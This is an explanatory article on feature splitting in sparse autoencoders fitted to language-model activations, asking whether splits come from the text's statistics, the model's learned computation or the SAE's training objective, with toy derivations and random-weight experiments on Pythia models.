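# Does feature splitting in sparse autoencoders come from the data or from the model?

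## What is feature splitting, and what could cause it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs each internal state of a language model from a few features out of a large dictionary. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a feature that responded to a broad kind of text, such as mathematics, is often replaced by several narrower ones, such as features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. The narrower features may correspond to distinctions the model learned, or they may reflect only which words are common in the text. They may also result from the SAE's training objective, which balances accurate reconstruction against using few features. People use SAEs to find out how a model works, so it matters which explanation is right.

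### Tokens, activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and the model first looks up the vector for every token in the text. Most language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts that vector into a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define its embeddings and layers, to make those probabilities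 fit real text better.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at a chosen place in the network for one token in a text. The same token has different activations in different texts because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens.

The individual numbers in an activation, one per neuron, rarely have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in small artificial networks. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more features than that, some of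 their directions must overlap. A readout along one of these directions then picks up interference from the features that overlap with it.

Interference between features is more tolerable when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that cuts off negative values recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, because one can use the positive half of the line and the other the negative half, and they are seldom active at the same time.

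### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many, one can try to find the directions from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this with one hidden layer. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a hidden layer of $n$ units, the standard form in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

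$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a constant vector from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix with $n$ rows, adds a bias and sets every negative number to zero (the ReLU). Each entry of $z$ belongs to one hidden unit, or latent, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The decoder, on the right, adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by the activation of its latent. A column is the decoder direction of that latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

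$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The L1 penalty, $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, is a constant times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes the SAE to reconstruct each input with little total activation. Bricken and colleagues hold every decoder column at length one. Without that constraint, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its columns to compensate.

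Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK. Its encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and its loss is the reconstruction error alone. This lets the researcher choose the exact number of active latents and avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero.

Dictionary size is the number of latents, $n$, and the expansion factor is $n/d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of 512 neurons, so their expansion factors run from 1 to 256. The same factors give much larger dictionaries on larger models. Even on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an expansion factor of 32 means 73,728 latents.

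The loss has no further terms. It makes no reference to what the text means or to what later layers do with an activation.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" after fitting dictionaries of increasing size to a one-layer transformer. Their best-known example involves base64, an encoding that writes binary data as strings of letters, digits and two symbols. With 512 latents, one latent is specific to base64 and seems to fire on every token of such strings. With 4,096 latents, there are three, which together seem to fire on the same tokens. One fires mainly on letters in base64 and another mainly on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text, which the researchers worked out after noticing its strong response to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. The three also differ a little in which next tokens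 they make more likely. With 16,384 latents, there are many more base64 latents.

Features for common words split too. One of the team's larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", in different kinds of text. The splits don't form a strict tree, because latents can also merge as the dictionary gets larger.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an idealised definition in terms of sets. If $\theta$ stands for the inputs on which the broad latent fires, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ for those of the narrower latents, then splitting means that

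$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \cdots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

The near-absence of overlap fits the demand for sparsity, because an input in several sets at once would make several latents fire.

A related fault is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model lost much of its preference for S as the first letter of the word. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, setting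 it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter was present, but anyone who treated the general latent as a complete detector would have missed it. Ordinary splits are easier to handle. The same family of SAEs has one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for an uppercase "L", and a user who wants both can combine them.

### How researchers score latents

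A hundred thousand latents are too many to read through by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), an explainer model receives 40 short passages in which a latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description such as "verbs that express a return". A scorer model then applies the description to other passages, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well it does this.

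The scorer's two common tasks are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens activate the latent. Researchers often report either result as an AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an older method, simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates at every token. Simulation takes more compute, and fuzzing scores correlate with it best among the methods that take less.

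An explanation that names the right token but ignores the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, as Paulo and colleagues warn, especially when the token is common. The difference is important for the question of where splits come from, because a token-specific latent, which fires on one token or a handful of tokens whatever the context, requires very little of the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore add a separate measure, token entropy. They take the passages that activate a latent most strongly and add up its activation for each distinct token $t$. Dividing by the total gives a share $p_t$ for each token, and the token entropy is

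$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t .$$

It is zero when a single token accounts for all the activation, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

A high auto-interpretability score is weak evidence about where a latent comes from. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while keeping some components at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in scores, so a small difference in score between two dictionaries may mean little if different teams scored them.

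### Three possible causes

Bricken and colleagues raised the question of data or model in the same paper that named feature splitting. They observed that activations depend both on the distribution of the text and on how the model transforms it, so fitting a dictionary "mixes data and model properties". A correlation in the text could survive the first part of the model and appear as an interesting latent, even if the model had done nothing interesting with it. To check for this, they refitted a dictionary to a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and they examined how latents affect the model's output. The SAE receives no information about that output during training, so an orderly effect on it has to be a property of the model.

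Their remark covers two possible causes of splitting, the statistics of the text and the computation the model has learned. A third is the SAE's own objective. The statistics of the text can affect a dictionary through the identity and frequency of tokens, the word co-occurrences that a model learns in training, and the sample of text on which researchers fit the SAE.

Activations reflect token identity and frequency even before training. An untrained transformer's embedding matrix is random but fixed, so every occurrence of "the" starts from the same vector. Activations for the same token therefore tend to be similar, and the most common tokens contribute most to the reconstruction error. A small dictionary has to cover many tokens with each latent, so enlarging it can give more tokens their own latent.

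Co-occurrence statistics, which record how often words appear near one another, affect feature splitting mainly through the model's training. Words from algebra share more neighbours with each other than with words from geometry, and both groups have more in common with each other than with words from cooking. Learning these groups within groups helps the model predict the next token, and its activations then have a nested structure that a larger dictionary can divide more finely.

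Researchers choose the text used to fit the SAE separately from the text used to train the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Paulo and colleagues found signs that SAEs for the model Gemma 2 9B depend on the sample of text. On 10 million tokens of web text, about 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. The researchers suggest that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to its dataset. The difference between the dictionaries is weak evidence by itself, because a larger dictionary could have more latents that fire rarely on any text. The stronger evidence is that the 30% fell to 15% on text closer to the SAE's training data.

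Learned computation is structure that exists only because the model's weights were trained. For example, a model may represent two kinds of base64 string differently because different tokens follow them, in which case the split corresponds to something the model does. A learned record of co-occurrence also fits this definition because training put it in the activations, even though its content comes from the text. Structure from the data and learned computation therefore overlap, and an experiment that only compares trained with untrained models cannot distinguish them.

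The SAE objective could produce splits from almost any activations. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would reveal no structure. Makelov and colleagues give a finite example, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, in which the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there are two true features. Across a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

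Chance in training also has some influence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on a layer of the model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their latents. The text and the model were the same in every run, so neither can explain the difference.

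Changing the objective can also stop the growth. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided up a small model's weights instead of its activations, and required that the parts an input does not need be removable in any combination. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available rose eightfold. On the same model, transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, kept using more latents as their dictionaries grew. This is evidence that the objective is a cause of splitting, but the evidence is limited because a model could represent fine distinctions in its activations without having separate weights for each.

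The cause of splitting can be hard to identify, as with the hundred latents for "the", because two explanations predict the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues considered that the model might represent "the" and "physics text" independently, and that the L1 penalty fuses them because the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. They also considered that the model might represent the combination with a dedicated feature. This would allow a sharper prediction than separate features, which would only add "words that follow *the*" to "words common in physics". They expected the second explanation to hold at least to some extent.

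### What each cause predicts

To help separate the causes, researchers can replace the model's weights with random ones and keep the text the same, or keep the trained model and fit the SAE to different text.

| Possible cause of splitting | Random weights, same text | Same trained model, different text for the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the text: token identity and frequency | Splitting continues, mostly into token-specific latents | Tokens common in the new text gain latents of their own |
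| Statistics of the text: co-occurrence learned in training | These splits disappear | These splits return wherever the new text covers the same topics |
| Statistics of the text: sample used for the SAE | The sample still shapes the dictionary | Splits follow the new sample |
| Learned computation | These splits disappear | These splits return wherever the new text calls on the same computation |
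| SAE objective | Splitting continues | Splitting continues, along whatever lines the new activations allow |

Randomizing a model's weights removes both learned co-occurrence and learned computation, so if a split disappears, either could have caused it. To tell which, researchers need either a representation that captures co-occurrence statistics without the rest of a language model, such as word vectors computed from those statistics, or a test of how changing a latent's activation affects later layers or the predicted next token. Retraining the model on different text would not help, because it changes both the learned co-occurrence and the learned computation.

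A split that survives random weights is also ambiguous, because token identity, the sample and the objective are all still in place. As a control, Heap and colleagues remove token identity by feeding a trained model a new random vector at every occurrence of every token, so that "the" no longer has a consistent embedding. Latents that depend on token identity should then lose their meaning, while pressure from the objective remains.

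Even in an untrained network, random attention mixes each position with earlier ones, so the activation carries some information about the surrounding words. Heap and colleagues also raise the possibility that random layers add sparse structure as well as preserving what was in the input. If they do, some of what remains after randomisation comes from the architecture, which is not among the causes in the table.

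## Why does a wider dictionary split features?

The SAE objective favours splitting whenever one pattern in the activations occurs only together with another, as a subclass does with its class. This holds for any collection of vectors with that structure, including randomly drawn vectors that involve no text or language model. Simple arithmetic explains why, and also predicts which features split first.

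### Dogs and labradors

Suppose a model's activation is $p$ on ordinary dog tokens and $p + c$ on labrador tokens, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. Suppose also that 20% of dog tokens are labrador tokens, and that dogs are rare enough in the text that we can ignore the SAE's constant vector.

A small dictionary may have only one latent for dogs. The direction that best reconstructs dog tokens is $p$ tilted about 13 degrees towards $c$. This latent fires on all dogs, including labradors, and leaves a mean squared error of about 0.15 per dog token.

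A dictionary with two latents can exactly reconstruct both kinds of token in two ways. The table shows the L1 penalty for each, which is the sum of the latents' activations.

| Directions of the two latents | Cost on an ordinary dog | Cost on a labrador | Mean cost per dog token |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1.08 |

With the first dictionary, both latents fire on a labrador at strength 1. With the second, a single latent fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$, because its direction has length one and $p + c$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstructions are equally good, so the L1 penalty favours the second dictionary. Its latent along $p$ fires only on dogs that are not labradors. The larger dictionary therefore has a "labrador" latent and an "other dogs" latent in place of the small dictionary's "dog" latent.

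If labradors make up a share $q$ of dog tokens, the second dictionary saves $q(2-\sqrt{2})$, or about $0.59q$, per dog token. That is 0.12 for labradors at 20% and 0.03 for poodles at 5%. The reconstruction error that a new latent removes grows with frequency in the same way. Frequent subclasses therefore get their own latents first, and rare ones get them only in a larger dictionary.

The saving also depends on the size of the distinction. If $c$ has length $m$, the saving is $q\,(1 + m - \sqrt{1+m^2})$, which for $m = 0.1$ is about a sixth of its value for $m = 1$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found an effect of this kind in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They used sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. At one attention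 head, the activations encode both names, with slightly longer vectors for the recipient. Their SAEs had a latent for almost every name as recipient, but never for more than 22 of the 216 names as giver. When the researchers shrank the recipients' vectors, more latents for givers appeared.

A nested pair can be recoded with the two latents it already has because $c$ never occurs without $p$. If $c$ also appeared by itself, the dictionary would still need a latent along $c$ for those tokens, and a latent along $p + c$ would have to be a third. Features that merely overlap therefore need a spare latent to split this way, which other features could also use.

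Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2024. They considered a gradual change in which the child's latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction and the parent's latent weakens to match. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout. In their proof the L1 cost on a child token falls from 2 to 1, because they let the decoder direction grow longer than one. With directions of length one the cost is

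$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Every small step lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a downhill path from separate latents to the split.

They also trained SAEs on artificial activations, without text or a language model. The activations were sums of four perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped firing when both were present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents stayed correct. The training objective and a feature that occurs only with another are therefore enough to cause this change.

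The result also holds without perfect nesting or an L1 penalty. When the child feature occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. The full pattern also appeared in a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents and has no L1 term. When that average is fixed, using one latent to represent two features frees another to reduce the reconstruction error.

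In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, consistent with the arithmetic. The text and the trained model could also contribute to this pattern, so this comparison isolates the cause much less well than the artificial data do.

### Why nested latents are unstable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, June 2026) gives a more general account. Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve, without assuming anything about how the activations arose. The analysis uses the standard loss with the L1 penalty, but leaves out the encoder and gives each input whichever non-negative latent activations minimise the loss.

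The resulting condition concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is off. For each latent $j$, divide its activation by its mean over all inputs and subtract one:

$$s_j = \frac{z_j}{\mathrm{mean}(z_j)} - 1.$$

This scaled activation is $-1$ when the latent is off and higher when it is on. For a latent $d$, each input on which it is off gives a list of the scaled activations of all the latents. At an optimum, some weighted average of these lists must equal the list of $-\cos\theta_{dj}$, where $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between the directions of latents $d$ and $j$. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the lists. For a pair of latents, this means that $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest scaled activations of one latent while the other is off.

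A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent fail this test. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its scaled activation is always $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two latents have the same direction. At any other angle, some small change lowers the loss.

In the takeover described in the previous section, the "dog" latent's activation can fall slightly on labradors while the "labrador" direction turns slightly towards "dog" to compensate. This works because "dog" is on whenever "labrador" is, so a small decrease does not take its activation below zero. If "labrador" sometimes fired while "dog" was off, the same change would require a negative "dog" activation, which the SAE does not allow. Inputs on which each latent fires without the other therefore keep two overlapping latents separate.

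Splitting restores stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. Suppose dogs make up 1% of all tokens, with "other dogs" firing on 0.8% and "labrador" on 0.2%. While "labrador" is off, the scaled activation of "other dogs" ranges from $-1$ to 124. The cosine between their directions is 0.71, and $-0.71$ lies inside that range, so the test succeeds. It also succeeds in the other direction, because the scaled activation of "labrador" ranges from $-1$ to 499 while "other dogs" is off.

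Absorption starts from a different point but also produces exclusive categories. The general latent survives, but only for members of the class that have no latent of their own, so it becomes another exclusive category. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting with a leftover category. If every dog breed had its own latent, the general dog latent would have nothing to represent.

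The disappearance of a general latent is therefore poor evidence about the model. When a wide dictionary has latents for letters in base64 and digits in base64 but none for base64 as a whole, the model may still represent base64 as a whole, because the objective would remove the general latent whether or not the model does.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, using the roughly 3,700 latents that were sufficiently active, which form some 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on the kind of web text used for training, but some did on very different text, such as code. This suggests that the SAE is close enough to an optimum for the theory to be informative.

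Dorrell states the theory's limits. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy them without being optimal. The tests covered pairs and samples of up to 100 latents, not the whole dictionary at once. The most important idealisation is that the encoder produces the best activations for every input, which a real SAE generally cannot do because it has to compute its latents with one matrix and a ReLU.

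### How far splitting can go

The example with two kinds of dog stops at two latents because a third would improve nothing, but real activations vary more. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, one optimal solution has a latent for every ray of data, where a ray is a set of points in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector $b$.

The reason is that no combination of latents can cost less than a straight line. If an SAE reconstructs an activation $x$ exactly, then

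$$\lVert x - b \rVert_2 = \Big\lVert \sum_d z_d w_d \Big\rVert_2 \le \sum_d z_d ,$$

since every direction $w_d$ has length one. The right-hand side is the L1 cost. It reaches its minimum when a single latent points directly from $b$ to $x$, so any input that needs two latents with different directions would be cheaper with a latent of its own. Points along one ray can share a latent, which simply fires more strongly for the more distant ones. When the penalty is very small, the best $b$ is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, known as the geometric median.

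Splitting can therefore end early if the data are simple. Dorrell gave an SAE 30 latents to represent points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents were ever active, one per arm. A larger penalty also makes splitting end sooner. With the loss $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, a new latent can help only if some activation has a reconstruction error with norm greater than $\lambda/2$, because otherwise the penalty on the latent outweighs the error it removes. Activations from a language model point in very many directions, so a dictionary of practical size will rarely have enough latents to cover them all.

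The rays need not correspond to meaningful categories. The earlier example of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, which Makelov and colleagues devised in 2024, shows this most clearly. The clusters' centres lie 2 units from the origin on opposite sides, while the random part of a typical point is about 10 units long. An SAE with only two latents finds one latent per cluster over a range of penalty weights.

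The 1,000-latent dictionary that beats the best two-latent dictionary needed no training. The researchers drew its encoder vectors at random from a scaled copy of the data distribution, used the same vectors, normalized to length one, as the decoder, and adjusted only the scale of the copy. Its loss was lower at every penalty weight they tested, up to the point where the two latents almost never fired. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample cannot explain the result. The SAEs they trained with many latents also used many of them. The extra latents reconstruct some of the scatter within each cluster, and that scatter makes up most of what there is to reconstruct.

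The same researchers saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. In the sentences about giving, the recipient's name comes either first or second. Their SAEs divided this property among ten or more latents, each firing on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. The latents resembled each other across random seeds and training sets more than chance would predict. Reproducibility is thus weak evidence that a split is meaningful, because the same activations and objective can produce the same arbitrary divisions. The researchers acknowledge that the best sparse description of the model may not include this property, in which case the extra latents would reflect distinctions that people have not identified.

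### When a split is worth making

If the loss rewards splitting almost without limit, it cannot tell a researcher when to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed a different measure, which counts how many bits it takes to transmit an activation by means of the dictionary. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each active value takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most about

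$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Identifying one active latent in a dictionary of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits. A wider dictionary usually lowers $L_0$ but raises $\log_2 D$, so beyond some width, further widening makes the description longer.

A public SAE on GPT-2 Small has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the activation's 768 numbers directly. A far wider dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one latent is ever active. The paper reports 13,993 bits for this dictionary, although its own formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than 1,405, so the wider dictionary compresses worse than the ordinary one despite having fewer active latents.

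The same idea gives a criterion for individual splits. Take two features, A and B, that each occur on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or it can have three mutually exclusive latents for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, so it always scores better on a sparsity objective if latents are plentiful. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare description lengths by adding up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to state whether it is on.

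| How often A and B occur together | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The combination is worth giving its own latent only if it occurs in more than about 2.5% of inputs, much as an English dictionary has an entry for "ice cream". If it is rarer, the split makes the description sparser but longer.

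Nested features are a harder case for this criterion. Encoding whether the input is a dog and then, if so, whether it is a labrador always takes fewer bits than encoding two exclusive latents. An ordinary SAE cannot make this saving because it cannot make one latent conditional on another. But the saving is tiny for rare classes. If dogs are 1% of tokens and labradors are a fifth of those, it is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Description length gives a strong reason to avoid splits on rare coincidences, but only a weak reason to avoid splitting dogs into "labrador" and "other dogs".

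Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the measure on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Latents that resembled pen strokes gave the shortest description. Wider and sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, a trend consistent with the one-latent-per-ray limit. A split that shortens the description reflects a real regularity in the activations, but that regularity may come from the text.

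### Do trained SAEs reach the optimum?

The optimal dictionary shows what an SAE gains by splitting features, but training may not reach that optimum. The strongest evidence that it can fall short comes from Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. Plascencia starts from a theorem in Lionel Levine's research agenda: for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and one along the normalised sum of the two features, as in the dog example. Plascencia then trained SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, varying the share of features that belonged to nested pairs from none to all.

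None of the 200 main runs produced a latent that combined two features in this way, and neither did any of 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure. None recovered all the true features either. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly with latents that mostly pointed between the true directions. Splits appeared only at the largest dictionary size, 512 latents, and only in a minority of runs. Plascencia calls a true feature "split" when two latents lie close to it, which is duplication rather than division into subclasses.

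These results show that the theory for two features can fail when many features share a small space and the SAE has to learn an encoder. They are less informative about the SAEs used on language models, where a much smaller share of latents is active. On average, between 23% and 48% of Plascencia's latents were active on each input, compared with 0.3% for the GPT-2 SAE (65 of 25,000). The argument for splitting depends on sparse solutions, which Plascencia's SAE had not found. In the less crowded data of Chanin and colleagues, trained SAEs did combine nested features as predicted. The objective therefore pushes an SAE towards splitting, but how much the SAE splits features depends on its training and on how crowded the activations are.

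That pressure doesn't depend on what produced the activations. The dog example requires only that $c$ never occurs without $p$, that labradors are reasonably frequent, and that $c$ is not too short. An untrained transformer could meet these conditions as well as a trained one, for example if $p$ is the random vector of a common token and $c$ is a trace of the words around it. A split is therefore evidence that the activations have structure, or at least scatter, but it is not evidence of where that structure or scatter came from.

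## Do untrained transformers give interpretable dictionaries?

An SAE fitted to an untrained transformer gives latents that a language model can describe. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they score about as well as the latents of the trained version. But most of the untrained model's latents fire on only one token or a handful of tokens, while the trained version also has latents that fire on many different tokens with a common theme. Text passed through random weights is therefore enough to produce a dictionary that looks interpretable, but not one that includes these thematic latents.

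### Shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran an early version of this test by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer and fitting a dictionary to the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement, so a difference between this dictionary and the original model's should come from the arrangement that training produced.

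Many latents of the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. The researchers could not make much sense of these latents, because the parts seemed arbitrary. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

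They reached this conclusion by looking through the latents, which they also published for readers to check. Token-specific latents alone would not have supported it, because the trained model has them too. The trained model's smallest dictionaries contain many latents that seem to fire on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Its larger dictionaries have several latents for "P" in different contexts, and these make different next tokens more likely. A model with shuffled weights makes no sensible predictions, so researchers cannot check its latents by their effect on the next token.

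### Five versions of the same model

Heap and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. Their study first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the revised version has a narrower title about what the metrics can distinguish. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia suits this test because its developers also published the weights from before training. The researchers fitted SAEs to the residual stream of five versions of each model.

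| Version | How the researchers made it | What the activations can still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Published weights | Everything |
| Step 0 | Weights from before training | A fixed random vector for each token |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | A fixed random vector for each token, with weights on the trained scale |
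| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices | Trained token vectors, including any co-occurrence statistics they hold |
| Control | Trained weights, with a new random vector at every occurrence of every token | No consistent link between a token and its vector |

The main SAEs were all TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 64. The researchers trained each one on 100 million tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of text for training language models. They sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote an explanation of each latent and scored it, mainly by fuzzing.

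On Pythia-6.9B, the trained version and the three random versions had overlapping scores across layers, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap to the trained version narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with the 2023 one-layer model, where they say auto-interpretability scores did separate random from trained weights.

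The paper plots its average scores without listing the numbers, but it gives individual results for randomly sampled latents of Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The next table averages the results for these 16 latents for four of the versions.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC | Token entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Token entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
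| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With only 16 latents per version, a difference of 0.02 in AUROC means nothing. The large differences match the full results. (The entropies appear to be on a rescaled version of the formula given earlier, since latents whose examples all have different active tokens still come out at only about 0.5.)

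The match between random and trained versions also held when the researchers trained SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models, and when they varied the width and sparsity of the dictionary on Pythia-160M. Detection scores showed a similar pattern to the fuzzing scores.

Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models had larger dictionaries, whose narrower latents may be easier to describe. At a fixed expansion factor, the dictionary grows from 32,768 latents on the smallest model to 262,144 on the largest. Their results on Pythia-160M give this explanation little support, because the metrics stayed stable while the dictionary grew eightfold. For the random versions, another possible reason is that random vectors overlap less in a wider space, so an SAE can tell tokens apart more cleanly. The typical cosine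 between two random vectors is about 0.04 in the smallest model's 512 dimensions and 0.016 in the largest model's 4,096.

### What the random versions isolate

Re-randomising all the weights removes every possible cause listed earlier except token identity and frequency, the sample of text, and the SAE objective. These remaining causes are enough to produce high scores.

Of the two re-randomised versions, one keeps the trained embeddings, in which related words may have similar vectors, and the other gives every token an unrelated random vector. Their scores are about the same, so the latents are easy to describe even without trained embeddings. It is enough that each token has its own vector and keeps it across texts.

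When the control removes this consistency, scores fall to chance, even though the SAE has the same objective and the model has its trained weights. The objective may still split latents in the control, as it does with artificial data, but it doesn't make them describable. The control is weaker evidence about learned computation, because a trained model that receives random vectors in place of words has nothing to apply that computation to. The low scores therefore don't show that the computation would be uninterpretable on real text.

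Measures of reconstruction gave similar results, with the random versions closer to the trained model than to the control, whose activations the SAEs reconstructed much less well. Among the random versions, step 0 differed most from the trained model, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the scale of the weights, and re-randomisation preserves the trained scale, whereas step 0 has the scale from before training. The comparison therefore depends somewhat on the choice of untrained model.

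One common measure of how well an SAE preserves the information a model uses is uninformative for untrained models. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. They divide this by how much worse it predicts when they replace the activations with zeros. An untrained model already predicts very poorly, so neither replacement can make its predictions much worse, and the ratio of two such small differences is meaningless.

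### Token-specific latents at every layer

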